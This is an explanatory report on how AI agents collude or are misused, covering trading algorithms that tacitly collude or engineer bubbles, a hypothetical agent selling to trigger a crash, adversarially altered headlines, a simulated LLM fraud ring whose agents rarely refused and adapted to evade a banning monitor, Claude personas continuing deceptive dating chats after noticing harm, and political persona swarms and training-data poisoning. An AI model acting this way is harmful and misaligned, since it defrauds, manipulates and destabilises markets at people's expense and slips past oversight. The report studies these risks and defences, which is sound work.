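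When there was little noise, the speculators used a price-trigger strategy. Each limits its trading as long as the price stays close to where it would be if they all did. If the price moves further, one of them has probably cheated, and the others respond by trading aggressively. Goldstein labels this "artificial intelligence".

When there was a lot of noise, the speculators could not have spotted a cheat, but they held back anyway because of a shared flaw in how they learned. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". In the two-trader example, if noise traders push the price up or down by 5 with equal chance and the other trader buys 2.5, an order for 3.75 earns 14.1 on average, against 12.5 for an order of 2.5. But a program that tries the larger order loses 4.7 when the noise traders push the price up, and earns 32.8 when they push it down.

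If an unlucky first try makes a large order look less profitable than it is, the program rarely places that order again, so its estimate stays too low. After a lucky first try, it repeats the order and soon corrects its estimate. Noise affects large orders more, because it changes the profit on an order of $x$ by $5x$ in either direction. Over many rounds, the program therefore discards too many aggressive options ("over-pruning") and settles on cautious ones. All the speculators learn this way, so they all end up too cautious.

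An earlier version of the paper, released by Dou and colleagues in 2024, adds that the threat of punishment kept profits high only where noise was limited and prices were not already very efficient. The learning bias kept profits high even where prices were efficient or noise was heavy.

Dou and colleagues call both of these collusion, but if tacit collusion requires agents to respond to one another, only the price-trigger strategy counts. The over-pruned traders are closer to a herd. They act alike because they learn in the same way, and none of them would retaliate against a trader that cheated. As with the pricing programs, better learning methods should remove the over-pruning but not the price-trigger punishment.

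Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, rejects the word "collusion" for both. He points out that collusion means a secret agreement, whereas the Wharton paper's abstract rules out any agreement, communication or intent. This objection is serious in law, where proof of intent matters, but weaker in economics. A single informed trader in Kyle's model also trades cautiously, so caution alone doesn't prove collusion. But the simulated speculators earned more than they would have by competing, at other traders' expense.

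Goldstein reports that prices became less informative and the market less liquid, meaning that an order of a given size moved the price further. Kyle's model suggests why the two go together. There the market maker chooses how strongly the price reacts to orders. With $n$ competing informed traders, the price moves by

$$\lambda = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{n+1}\cdot\frac{\sigma_v}{\sigma_u}$$

for each unit ordered, where $\sigma_v$ measures how much the asset's value varies and $\sigma_u$ how much noise traders buy and sell. On average the price closes $n/(n+1)$ of the gap. Two competitors give a first factor of 0.47 and close two thirds of the gap. Two colluders behave like a single trader, which gives 0.50 and closes half. Everyone's orders then move the price about 6% more, including those of ordinary savers. This assumes that the market maker knows the informed traders are acting as one.

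It is unclear how much of this carries over to real trading. Goldstein argues that differences between the laboratory and the real world are less of a concern in experiments on algorithms than in experiments on people, because the algorithm itself is the thing under study. That seems right only if trading firms use similar algorithms, let them learn from each other's trades for a long time, and don't retrain them when something looks odd. The study was also still going through peer review, and Dou and colleagues say the *American Economic Review* asked for revisions in July 2025.

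### Two sellers who punish a cheat

Abada and Lambin objected that programs in the pricing experiments may keep prices high only because they stop experimenting too early. The same objection applies to trading. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) examines it for a routine task, selling a large holding in pieces. Two agents each have 100 shares, priced at 10, and ten rounds in which to sell them. Every sale lowers the price for both agents, and part of the drop is permanent while the rest lasts only for that round. Each agent ends up with 987 of the original 1,000 if both sell ten shares a round, but only 960 if both sell everything at once. Selling slowly is better for the pair, but each agent has an incentive to sell slightly ahead of the other.

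The researchers trained ten pairs of agents on 40,000 practice sales each, using neural networks instead of Q-learning's table. The agents saw past prices and their own past trades, but not each other's trades. In all ten pairs, both agents had lower costs than if they had competed, but higher costs than if both had sold evenly. They learned to sell less in the early rounds and more later.

To see what sustained this pattern, Koulouris and Campajola trained a new agent against a fixed copy of the usual schedule, and it found a selling plan that earned more. They then returned to the original pairs and forced one agent to open with the first trade of that plan. The other agent could see the price but not who had traded. In every pair, it sold faster on average over rounds two to five, which drove the price down while the cheating agent still held shares. The cheating agent lost more than it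 had gained, while the punishing agent's result barely changed.

Too little experimenting is unlikely to explain the collusion, because the agents kept trying random trades throughout training, including amounts above and below what a competitor would sell. The collusion is also odd because the game has a known end. In the last round there is no future punishment left to threaten, so a trader who reasons backwards should cheat then, and therefore in the round before, and so on to the start. Perhaps agents that learn from experience don't reason this way.

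The experiment had almost no noise, so it supports what Dou and colleagues found for quiet markets but does not show whether agents could punish a cheat in a noisy one. It also had only two sellers. The harm is milder than in price-fixing, because a careful fund manager who sold two holdings would also sell slowly, and the only losers are buyers who would otherwise have paid less.

Crypto markets might make cheating easier to spot, because a public blockchain records every trade and the account behind it, so traders would not have to guess from the price. But automated traders there can profit at others' expense without a partner. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, explains that blockchains replaced dealers with automated market makers, programs that set prices by formula, and gave "block builders" control over the order of trades. Whoever controls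 the order can trade ahead of a customer.

Under a common pricing formula, the number of tokens in a pool times the number of dollars must stay constant. If a pool holds 100 tokens and \$10,000, a customer who buys 10 tokens should pay \$1,111. But a bot that sees the order coming can buy 5 tokens first for \$526. The customer then pays \$1,238, and the bot sells its 5 tokens back for \$654. The bot makes about \$127, exactly the amount the customer overpaid. Because a single bot can do this, high profits alone are not evidence that crypto bots are colluding.

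### Traders that plan a bubble

Traders who hold back leave an existing error in the price. A newer study looks at traders who create one. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) introduced it to general readers, and the research itself is by Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, with Goldstein and Ji. The simulated market contains three kinds of participant:

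- positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen
- arbitrageurs, who trade against wrong prices but have limited means to do so
- a few informed speculators, who know what the asset is worth

A simplified version shows where the profit comes from. The asset is worth 100 and trades at 100, and each unit bought again raises the price by 1. The speculators buy $X$ units between them and pay $100+X$. Feedback investors react to the rise by buying $m$ units for every unit the price went up, which lifts the price to $100+X+mX$. When the speculators sell, the price drops back by $X$, so they receive $100+mX$. Their profit is

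$$X\,\big[(100+mX)-(100+X)\big] = (m-1)X^2,$$

which is positive only if $m$ is greater than 1, that is, if the feedback investors buy more than the speculators did.

With $m=1.5$ and two speculators who buy 2 units each, the speculators pay 104 per unit, the price climbs to 110, and they sell at 106, so each earns 4. The feedback investors have paid 110 per unit for 6 units worth 100 each.

At 110, however, each speculator would rather sell first, because the first to sell gets 108. That fall in price makes the feedback investors sell 3 units. If the other speculator sells 2 units at the same time as they do, it gets only 103, less than it paid. Dou calls this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that suits everyone at the start no longer suits them once the bubble is large. Punishment is also weak, because a speculator that drops out early may prevent the bubble from forming,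 which leaves little profit for the others to withhold.

The simulated speculators overcame both problems. They used reinforcement learning (learning from rewards, as in Q-learning) and a planning module that predicts how today's trade will change tomorrow's market. Without messages or shared intent, they learned to buy together and later sell together, and they enforced this coordination with a combination of price triggers. They could also do the reverse, pushing a price below its value. When feedback trading was strong, they settled on these destabilising strategies, and Goldstein reports more volatile prices and crash-like reversals.

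This is collusion in the full sense, since the speculators respond to one another and gain at the feedback investors' expense. However, the experiment assumes that these investors keep chasing prices. Real investors may stop after losing money a few times, or find other advisers, and the danger depends on how many continue. Economists also disagree about whether AI agents would outwit people. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that AI agents can learn how people think and react, while people may be unable to anticipate the agents. Goldstein says that humans have the advantage in many cases in early theoretical work.

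### Crowds that need no collusion

Herding can also damage a market. If a thousand funds use similar models and read the same headline, they may all sell within a minute, even though each would be better off if the others did something else. Colluding traders, by contrast, want their partners to act as they do, as long as nobody outside the group joins in.

Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen studied nearly one million institutional fund holdings and found that portfolios had grown more alike as AI use spread, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading*. The trend was strongest among firms that used AI most. In their model, a signal that predicts prices loses half its excess return in about 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI was widespread. Funds might have become more alike for other reasons, such as buying shares in the same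 few large technology companies, and similar holdings do not show that anyone coordinated.

How similarly AI agents behave depends on the kind of software they use. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. An investor who expects others to leave has a reason to leave too, because those who stay may bear the cost. Q-learning investors coordinated well, but when the fund's assets might default, they withdrew too much and made the fund more fragile. Language-model investors understood the structure of the problem but held differing beliefs about it, so they were less coordinated and harder to predict. Results about simple learning programs such as Q-learning may therefore not hold for language models.

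Groups of language models can also destabilise financial systems. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested a broad set of leading models in three simulated settings: a bank run, lenders deciding whether to renew a company's loans, and a crowdfunding campaign. The agents produced substantial instability without being told to. In a bank run, each depositor responds to what the others do or might do, so this is more than herding in the narrow sense. But it isn't collusion, because the depositors who run don't gain as a group and they cause a failure that most of them would have preferred to avoid.

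Automated traders worsened the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Aldridge cites research which found that high-frequency trading firms amplified the crash as other traders stopped offering to buy, but did not start it.

### Agents that profit from a crisis

OECD's *Potential Market Crisis from Autonomous AI Trading Systems* (2025) describes a warning from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, that autonomous systems might deliberately create crises to increase their profits. Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns* lists this separately from the committee's other concern, that many systems might adopt similar strategies and so deepen a slump or inflate a bubble.

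Even a single agent might try to cause a market crash when its owner has only told it to make money. Suppose it holds contracts that pay \$50 million if a market falls sharply, and the chance of such a fall this month is 2%. By selling heavily at a bad moment, it could raise the chance to 5%, at a cost of \$1 million. The extra three percentage points are worth \$1.5 million on average, so an agent that seeks only to maximise expected profit would go ahead.

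An agent that learns by trial and error would struggle to discover this because severe crises are rare. It might learn from smaller events, for instance that a burst of selling on a quiet afternoon makes other traders panic, and then do the same on a larger scale. An agent that plans ahead, or a language model that has read about past crashes, wouldn't need that experience. The bubble experiments come closest to demonstrating this, since the speculators learned on their own that instability was profitable and then produced it. However, they needed one another's cooperation and plenty of investors who chased prices.

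People could cause a similar crisis by deceiving the agents. The Straits Times reports an experiment by Advije Rizvani, Giovanni Apruzzese and Pavel Laskov, who built ten trading models that used language models to judge whether news was good or bad for a share. All ten made money over 14 months. The researchers then fooled every model with changes to headlines that a human reader would hardly notice, such as swapping letters for near-identical characters. In the worst case, tampering with news about one share on one day cut a model's total return by about 18 percentage points. If many funds relied on the same model, a manipulator could use one false headline to move them all at once, without the funds intending to act together.

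### How far real markets have got

No regulator or researcher appears to have confirmed a case of autonomous agents colluding in a real financial market, but such collusion may have gone undetected. Goldstein notes that data for studying the question are scarce, and that investigators detect human collusion by looking for messages or shared intent. Agents that collude through prices leave no evidence of either. Trading behaviour can also be ambiguous, because an unusually cautious group of traders could be colluding, making the same learning errors, or unsure what an asset is worth.

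Bank of England officials have raised the possibility of collusion for some years. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, gave an early warning in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech about AI models and financial stability. Global Trading's piece of the same title reports his concern that "deep trading agents" might collude in ways that escape detection or make markets more volatile. Hall did not think this was already happening. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Les Commons's report *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

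In November 2026, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten liquidity, the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month, the committee's own assessment considered agents that act alike because they rely on similar information and agents that interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These statements describe possible risks and include no reported cases.

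Most financial firms still keep people in charge of decisions. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. Of the 105 that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden had said in June that investors were using AI largely for lower-risk tasks such as research, though The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* adds that autonomous use could rise rapidly.

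An agent that only advises a human trader can't by itself punish a rival within seconds or unwind a bubble on cue, so the survey suggests that the conditions in the simulations are still uncommon in Britain. But it covers only the firms that took part, and it counts firms rather than trades. Dou and colleagues' price-trigger strategy needs only a few large informed traders in the same market. Three such traders could let their agents trade alone, and the survey could still show that most firms keep a human in charge.

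## Groups of agents that defraud people online

No one has confirmed a case of agents colluding in a financial market, but the companies that make language models have caught criminals using agents to defraud people online. Agents that work for one criminal share a goal, so, unlike colluding traders, they don't need threats to hold the group together. It is less clear how much the agents gain from working together, and how much of the organising is still done by people.

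### What a group adds at each stage

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report on accounts the company had banned, divides a scam into a "ping" that makes contact, a "zing" that stirs up an emotion such as love, greed or fear, and a "sting" that takes the money. In a romance scam, these might be an advert for a dating service, weeks of affectionate private messages, and a request for help with a hospital bill.

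One fraudster can do all of this alone, but accomplices make each stage easier. They can reply publicly to an offer and claim that it worked for them, so that a stranger's post seems to have independent support. They can also divide up roles in private conversations, so that a supposed financial adviser confirms what a supposed girlfriend said, and tell one another which approaches have failed. Human gangs already work this way, and agents could do the same with far less labour.

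### A simulated fraud ring

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much agents gain by working together. The study appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and some of its authors had also worked on the earlier simulation comparing groups with and without a leader.

The researchers started from OASIS, an existing social network simulator in which agents post, comment and follow one another while a recommendation system decides which posts each agent sees. They added private messages, because most of the persuasion happens there. They also let users transfer money, click on links and hand over personal details.

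The main experiments had 100 ordinary users and ten fraudsters, all of them language models. Each user had an age, a gender and a personality, and ran on Qwen-2.5-32B, a mid-sized open-weight model. The researchers varied the model behind the fraudsters. They told the fraudsters to get as many users as possible to transfer money, and let each one decide how to do it and whether to cooperate. The fraudsters could recognise one another's posts, exchange private messages and read a shared record of the group's progress.

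The scams covered 28 types from a Stanford classification of fraud, including fake lottery prizes, work-at-home jobs, bogus charities and romance. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, wrote the opening posts. The final set had 2,800 posts, 100 for each type, and each main experiment began with 140 of them.

Ren and colleagues used two measures of success:

$$R_{\text{pop}} = \frac{\text{users defrauded}}{\text{all users}}, \qquad R_{\text{conv}} = \frac{\text{private conversations that ended in fraud}}{\text{all private conversations between fraudsters and users}}.$$

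| Model behind the fraudsters | Users defrauded (%) | Conversations that ended in fraud (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 60.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 17 | 76.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11 | 45.8 |
| o4-mini | 6 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 | 0.0 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that fraud correlates strongly with general ability, which they scored from 0 to 1 using tests of coding, mathematics and other skills. No model that scored below 0.7 defrauded more than 6% of users. But the share ranged from 5% to 41% among the five models that scored above 0.8, and o4-mini, which scored highest, defrauded only 6%. Ability seems to be necessary for this kind of fraud, but it doesn't guarantee success.

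Llama 3.1 405B often chose to do nothing, but the other models almost always carried out the fraud, even though their instructions openly stated its criminal purpose. Of those models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, at 0.3% of the time. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models to refuse harmful questions in a chat, and this training doesn't carry over to agents that act step by step.

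DeepSeek-R1 did the most damage, mainly because it reached more people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly more persuasive in private but found fewer victims. The R1 fraudsters contacted 75 of the 100 users privately, while the DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters contacted only 16. R1 also kept its posts in circulation by writing 1,548 public comments, compared with GPT-4o's 193. Activity alone was not enough, since Qwen-2.5-72B wrote more posts than R1 but defrauded only 2% of users.

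### What communication was worth

To isolate the effect of teamwork, Ren and colleagues ran the R1 group again without letting the fraudsters share information or plan in private. The share of users defrauded fell from 41% to 17%, and the share of conversations that ended in fraud fell from 60.2% to 35%. Conversations were about 1.7 times as likely to end in fraud when the fraudsters could communicate, but 2.4 times as many users were defrauded, so communication probably also helped the fraudsters reach more people.

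A difference of 24 percentage points is unlikely to be chance. It is much larger than the variation between experiments that seem to have used the same set-up, in which DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11%, 12%, 15% and 18% of users. Gaps of only a few points between models or conditions mean little. However, the 24-point difference is a result for one model, R1, which was unusually good at teamwork.

In one example, an R1 agent took the lead in private and gave its accomplices roles to play, such as relatives or officials. The researchers had not appointed a leader, so a group that starts without one may develop one. Accomplices also commented on 15% of the posts by R1 fraudsters, compared with 9% of those by DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters.

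Most of the other groups failed, and another language model reviewed samples of their work to see why. It found that they mainly repeated steps, failed to notice when to stop, or drifted away from the task. Repetition appeared in 87% of samples from Qwen-2.5-72B and 70% from GPT-4o, but only 9% from R1. Claude 4 Sonnet drifted off task in 42% of its samples. These figures rest on only 20 to 33 samples per model, but they suggest that poor teamwork limited the harm. Newer models that keep better track of long tasks may not have that limit.

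### Three countermeasures

Ren and colleagues tested three defences, mostly against fraudsters running on DeepSeek-V3 or on Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning. The table gives the percentage of users defrauded, then the percentage of conversations that ended in fraud.

| Defence | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 / 45.8 | 10.0 / 52.9 |
| Warnings on posts and in private chats | 10.0 / 50.0 | 8.0 / 46.2 |
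| Removal of suspected fraudsters | 3.0 / 6.7 | 2.0 / 16.7 |
| All users share what they know about scams | 2.0 / 12.5 | – |

Warnings did little to reduce the number of victims. The drop is no bigger than the differences between repeated experiments, though the labels appeared only halfway through, when some users may already have paid. Ren and colleagues read the rise in DeepSeek-V3's success rate in private conversations, from 45.8% to 50%, as a sign that the model adapted to the warnings. That seems too strong, because their counts of private contacts imply only about 24 conversations for this model. With 24 conversations, the rise would be one extra success, from 11 to 12.

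Removing accounts worked much better. A monitoring agent read each account's public posts and comments and banned those it judged fraudulent. It caught roughly 75% to 90% of the fraudsters, depending on the test, and mostly missed those whose activity looked largely ordinary. The researchers then let the surviving fraudsters study what a banned accomplice had done in public and adjust their behaviour. Over five rounds of bans, the share that the monitor could detect fell from about 90% to about 75%. The monitor still caught most fraudsters after five rounds, but real platforms and criminals spend years adapting to each other.

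The monitor banned none of the roughly 1,000 honest users across ten runs. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean as many as 300,000 wrongful bans on a network with 100 million honest users. The monitor also ran on DeepSeek-V3, the model that had written the opening posts, which may have made those posts easier to recognise.

**Information sharing** did about as well as removal. The researchers told users who spotted or fell for a scam to warn others, and the results were nearly as good when only half of the users had this instruction. Unlike simulated users, who do as they are told, real victims may be too ashamed to post about a scam. But information sharing does not require anyone to identify the fraudsters' accounts first.

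### From simulated victims to real ones

The 41% figure depends heavily on the model that plays the victims, and nobody knows how real people would compare with those models, so it does not estimate how many people a group of agents could defraud. When DeepSeek-V3 played the fraudsters, 11% of simulated users lost money if they ran on Qwen-2.5-32B, 4% if they ran on the larger Qwen-2.5-72B, and 1% if they ran on DeepSeek-V3 itself.

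A small experiment suggests that language-model agents can win real people's trust. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 participants chatted with two partners they believed were human, one of whom was a language-model agent. They trusted the agent more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human operator's. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), which discusses the experiment, adds that the conversations lasted a week and that popular safety filters flagged none of the romance-scam dialogues. But complying with a request in a study is very different from sending someone your savings, and each participant dealt with only one agent, not a group.

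The simulated network also had one fraudster for every ten users. When the researchers kept ten fraudsters and raised the number of users from 100 to 200 and then 500, the share of users defrauded fell from 12% to 7.5% and then 1.4%. But the number of victims rose from 12 to 15 before falling to 7.

The researchers also assigned the criminal aim and told each fraudster that it had partners. The experiment shows that agents can carry out a fraud together when told to, but it is no evidence that agents given an honest task would start one on their own.

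Payment was also unrealistically easy, because a simulated user could send money in a single step that no bank could delay or reverse. In reality, some of the money can be stopped, as it was in the operation across 97 countries described in Interpol's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026).

### Scams that investigators have found

The largest documented case of AI personas in a scam comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A studio based in China built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 personas running on Anthropic's model Claude talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep chatting. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages, or about 170,000 a day. Without AI, the studio would have needed 170 typists, if one person can type 1,000 messages a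 day.

The apps still needed people, and showed roughly one real person for every three AI personas. These were gig workers who could appear on a live video call or follow a user on social media when the user grew suspicious. A second model suggested replies for them to send.

The personas ran autonomously within each conversation, but the studio had fixed the stages of the conversation in advance, and its software decided which workers and personas each user saw. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the personas consulted one another or planned together. The network was therefore a very large, centrally run operation, quite different from the group that Ren and colleagues simulated.

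Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the payments or the deception behind it. In a few cases the model identified the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user mentioned a serious illness, but carried on. The simulated fraudsters also rarely refused, even though they had been told outright that they were committing fraud.

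People did more of the work in an operation that OpenAI calls "Date Bait", which targeted Indonesian men and very probably ran from Cambodia. Adverts led targets to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The conversation then moved to Telegram, where some replies were automated and others came from human operators using ChatGPT, before a human "mentor" pressed the target to pay for a series of tasks. The operation had a reception team and a supervisor team, and its staff used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. OpenAI thinks the operation probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but the evidence comes mainly from what the scammers typed, which the company couldn't verify.

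In a third case, people ran the scams themselves and used AI only as a tool. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably in the Cambodian city of Poipet, whose members posed as lovers, investment experts and police officers. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, forge documents and keep records of workers' debts and fines. Those records, along with some conversations that mentioned detention and escape attempts, suggest that some of the scammers were captives.

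Other cases from 2025 and 2026 look similar. Anthropic (2025) reports a romance scam bot, which the company's later report describes as a service that wrote dating messages for other scammers. In *Handwritten playbook uncovered in overseas romance scam*, an FBI agent told WMAR-2 News about a Cambodian compound where thousands of people had worked from a day-by-day plan on a whiteboard until police dismantled it in early 2026. He said AI could mask scammers' accents and make them sound more convincing. Starks (2026), in *West African scammers targeted in joint international government-industry operation*, reports that police and technology companies rescued 117 trafficking victims when they moved against West African scam operations in October 2026. Gangs that could leave the whole job to agents would have less reason to hold people captive.

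In each of the cases described in detail, people set the aim, designed the scam and divided the work, and agents took over part of the talking. No investigator has reported agents that organised a fraud among themselves, as the R1 group did in simulation. Agents that simply replace workers may matter more in the near term, because a gang with a working script can use them to run it on thousands more people, even if the agents aren't clever.

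Threat reports from OpenAI and Anthropic are incomplete because each company can observe only the accounts that use its own models. DeepSeek-R1, the model that was most successful at fraud in the simulation, is open-weight. A gang that ran it on its own computers would not appear in any AI company's records, so a social network, a bank or a victim would have to notice the fraud.

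## Political manipulation by networks of AI personas

Investigators have learned a fair amount about who makes political personas and how, but very little about their effect, which is harder to measure than the effect of fraud. A fraudster can tell that a scam worked because the money arrives, but a political operator wants people to vote differently, keep quiet, or stop trusting an election, and nobody, including the operator, can easily tell whether a campaign achieved that.

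### What makes a group of personas a swarm

The best-known account of AI swarms comes from Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article by 22 researchers in the journal *Science*. It makes an argument and reports no experiment. A malicious swarm, in their definition, is a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

1. The agents keep lasting identities and memories.
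2. They work towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's responses.
4. They need very little human oversight.
5. They can operate on several platforms.

Suppose someone wants a town to reject a new bus lane. With an older botnet, the operator schedules 500 accounts to post the same slogan at nine in the morning and like one another's posts, so that the site's algorithm ranks it as a popular topic. Anyone who searches for the slogan finds all 500 copies. In a swarm of AI personas, one might pose as a shopkeeper worried about deliveries and another as a cyclist who dislikes the junction. If a resident replies that the lane would help her mother get to hospital, the personas can switch from complaining about buses to complaining about the cost. A month later, the shopkeeper persona still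 gives the same details about the delivery that went wrong.

Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to improve through testing. A swarm could show slightly different messages to different people, keep the versions that get the best response, and repeat this millions of times. It could also stay in a community for years and slowly change how its members talk. Schroeder and colleagues imagine a single adversary running thousands of personas that adapt on their own and occasionally synchronise with a central node. Such a group would fall between one with a leader and one without.

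Few of these abilities have appeared together outside a laboratory. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a later study of the risks in Mali and Ethiopia, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They distinguish swarms from two simpler uses of AI, by people producing content and by operators centrally managing networks of synthetic personas. They regard swarms that revise their own goals as speculative. They expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying the strategy, local knowledge and accounts, and AI supplying volume and translation.

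### Why a false crowd misleads

The first harm Schroeder, Cha and colleagues discuss is synthetic consensus, the false appearance that many independent people hold a view. They argue that people adjust their opinions to their peers more than to evidence. A swarm could make a view look like the majority's by planting it in many unconnected communities and liking its own posts there.

Readers are not being foolish when they take a crowd seriously. If a hundred people look into something separately and most reach the same conclusion, that is good evidence. But it is good evidence only because they looked separately, and a standard result in statistics shows how much depends on this. Let $n$ people estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and let the errors of any two people have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

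$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)r\big].$$

If $n_{\text{eff}}$ fully independent people made the estimate, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

With a correlation of $r = 0.1$, 1,000 voices give a reader about as much information as ten independent ones, since $n_{\text{eff}} = 1000/100.9 \approx 10$. Adding more voices hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/r$, which at this correlation is ten, even for a million voices.

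Real people's opinions could easily have a correlation of 0.1, because people read the same newspapers and talk to the same friends. Readers should therefore give even an honest crowd less weight than the same number of independent opinions. In a swarm with one operator, the correlation is close to 1, so a thousand personas provide about as much evidence as one person's opinion, and perhaps less, since the operator may not believe what the personas write.

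Readers who mistake one person's personas for independent people can become far too confident in what those personas say. Suppose an independent person has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. One such person's answer multiplies the odds in its favor by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. Ten independent people who all agree multiply them by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so a reader who started out undecided should be 98% sure. If the ten are personas run by one person, the reader should be only 60% sure.

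The formula covers only random error, but a swarm also pushes the average in a chosen direction. Suppose 30 residents comment on the bus lane, 18 in favour and 12 against. If 40 personas join the opposition, 52 of the 70 commenters, or 74%, appear to oppose a plan that most of the residents who commented support. Forty agents can therefore reverse the apparent majority in a local group, but doing so on a national platform would take a very large number.

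### Other routes to harm

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call the routes to harm they describe "conditional claims that may materialize". They think harm is most likely where platforms reward engagement over authenticity. They also distinguish what has already happened from what they expect.

| Route | Already documented | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic consensus | Simple botnets repeat messages to fake agreement | Varied, adaptive personas fake it across many communities |
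| Tailored messages | Language models write tailored, persuasive text and have shifted firmly held beliefs in laboratories | Each community receives its own version of events |
| Harassment | Conventional trolling | Thousands of personas adapt their abuse to the target's responses |
| Contaminated training data | A pro-Kremlin network publishes articles apparently meant for web crawlers | Future models absorb the falsehoods |
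| Doubt about electoral bodies | Trust in public institutions has declined | Coordinated doubts make people accept a postponed election or a rejected result |

Tailored messages can do damage even if each one is only slightly misleading. A swarm might tell farmers that a trade deal favours the cities and tell city-dwellers that it favours farmers. The two groups would then find it harder to agree on anything, because they would hold opposite beliefs about whom the deal favours.

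Harassment doesn't depend on persuading anyone. If a thousand accounts abuse a journalist, the journalist may leave public life before the platform's staff can work out whether the abuse is organised or spontaneous. Fake accounts can also silence people without writing to them. MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) describes Chinese operations that used thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts, presumably to get them suspended.

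Attempts to contaminate training data, sometimes called "LLM grooming", are further along than the other projected threats. The "Pravda" network copies its articles across hundreds of web domains that are awkward to use and get few visitors. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues infer that the network is aimed mainly at the software that collects text for training language models. It is less clear how much of this text influences what models write.

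An operator who can plant a false story where chatbots search may not need to wait for a new model to be trained on it. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, someone published a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused the Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published on 2 November. Training a new model usually takes longer than two weeks, so the tools had most likely found the claims on the live web.

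Gordon (2026), in *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections*, reports that Kremlin operations already use AI to stoke mistrust in Western electoral processes. These operations do not necessarily use swarms. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues worry about a slower attack, in which personas raise small doubts about electoral commissions, courts or statistics offices for months before anyone needs to exploit those doubts.

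Swarms might do harm even after someone exposes them. People who know that much of what they read online is synthetic may stop trusting real strangers, or accuse opponents of being bots. Some will move to private groups, and others will listen only to celebrities and verified accounts, so ordinary people will have a smaller audience. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also see possible benefits, since private groups can have better norms and professional journalism might regain readers. Platforms also have a commercial reason to act before users leave, though perhaps only to do as much as is needed to keep them.

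### A simulated campaign

The swarm in the *Science* article coordinates largely by itself. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* whether language-model agents would coordinate this way if they shared a political aim. They built a small social network modelled on X, with 50 agents that all ran on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B.

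Ten of the agents were campaigners, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that nobody else knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 American election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's message and half against it. Each simulation ran for 50 steps. At every step, an agent saw up to 100 recommended posts, half of them from accounts it followed, and could post, comment, re-share or follow.

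The researchers varied what the campaigners knew about one another and ran each version three times. In the first version, the campaigners knew only their shared aim, not who their teammates were. In the second, they had a list of their teammates' names. In the third, they also met in private every five steps to review how their posts had done. Each campaigner proposed three ideas, and a separate agent merged these into a joint strategy.

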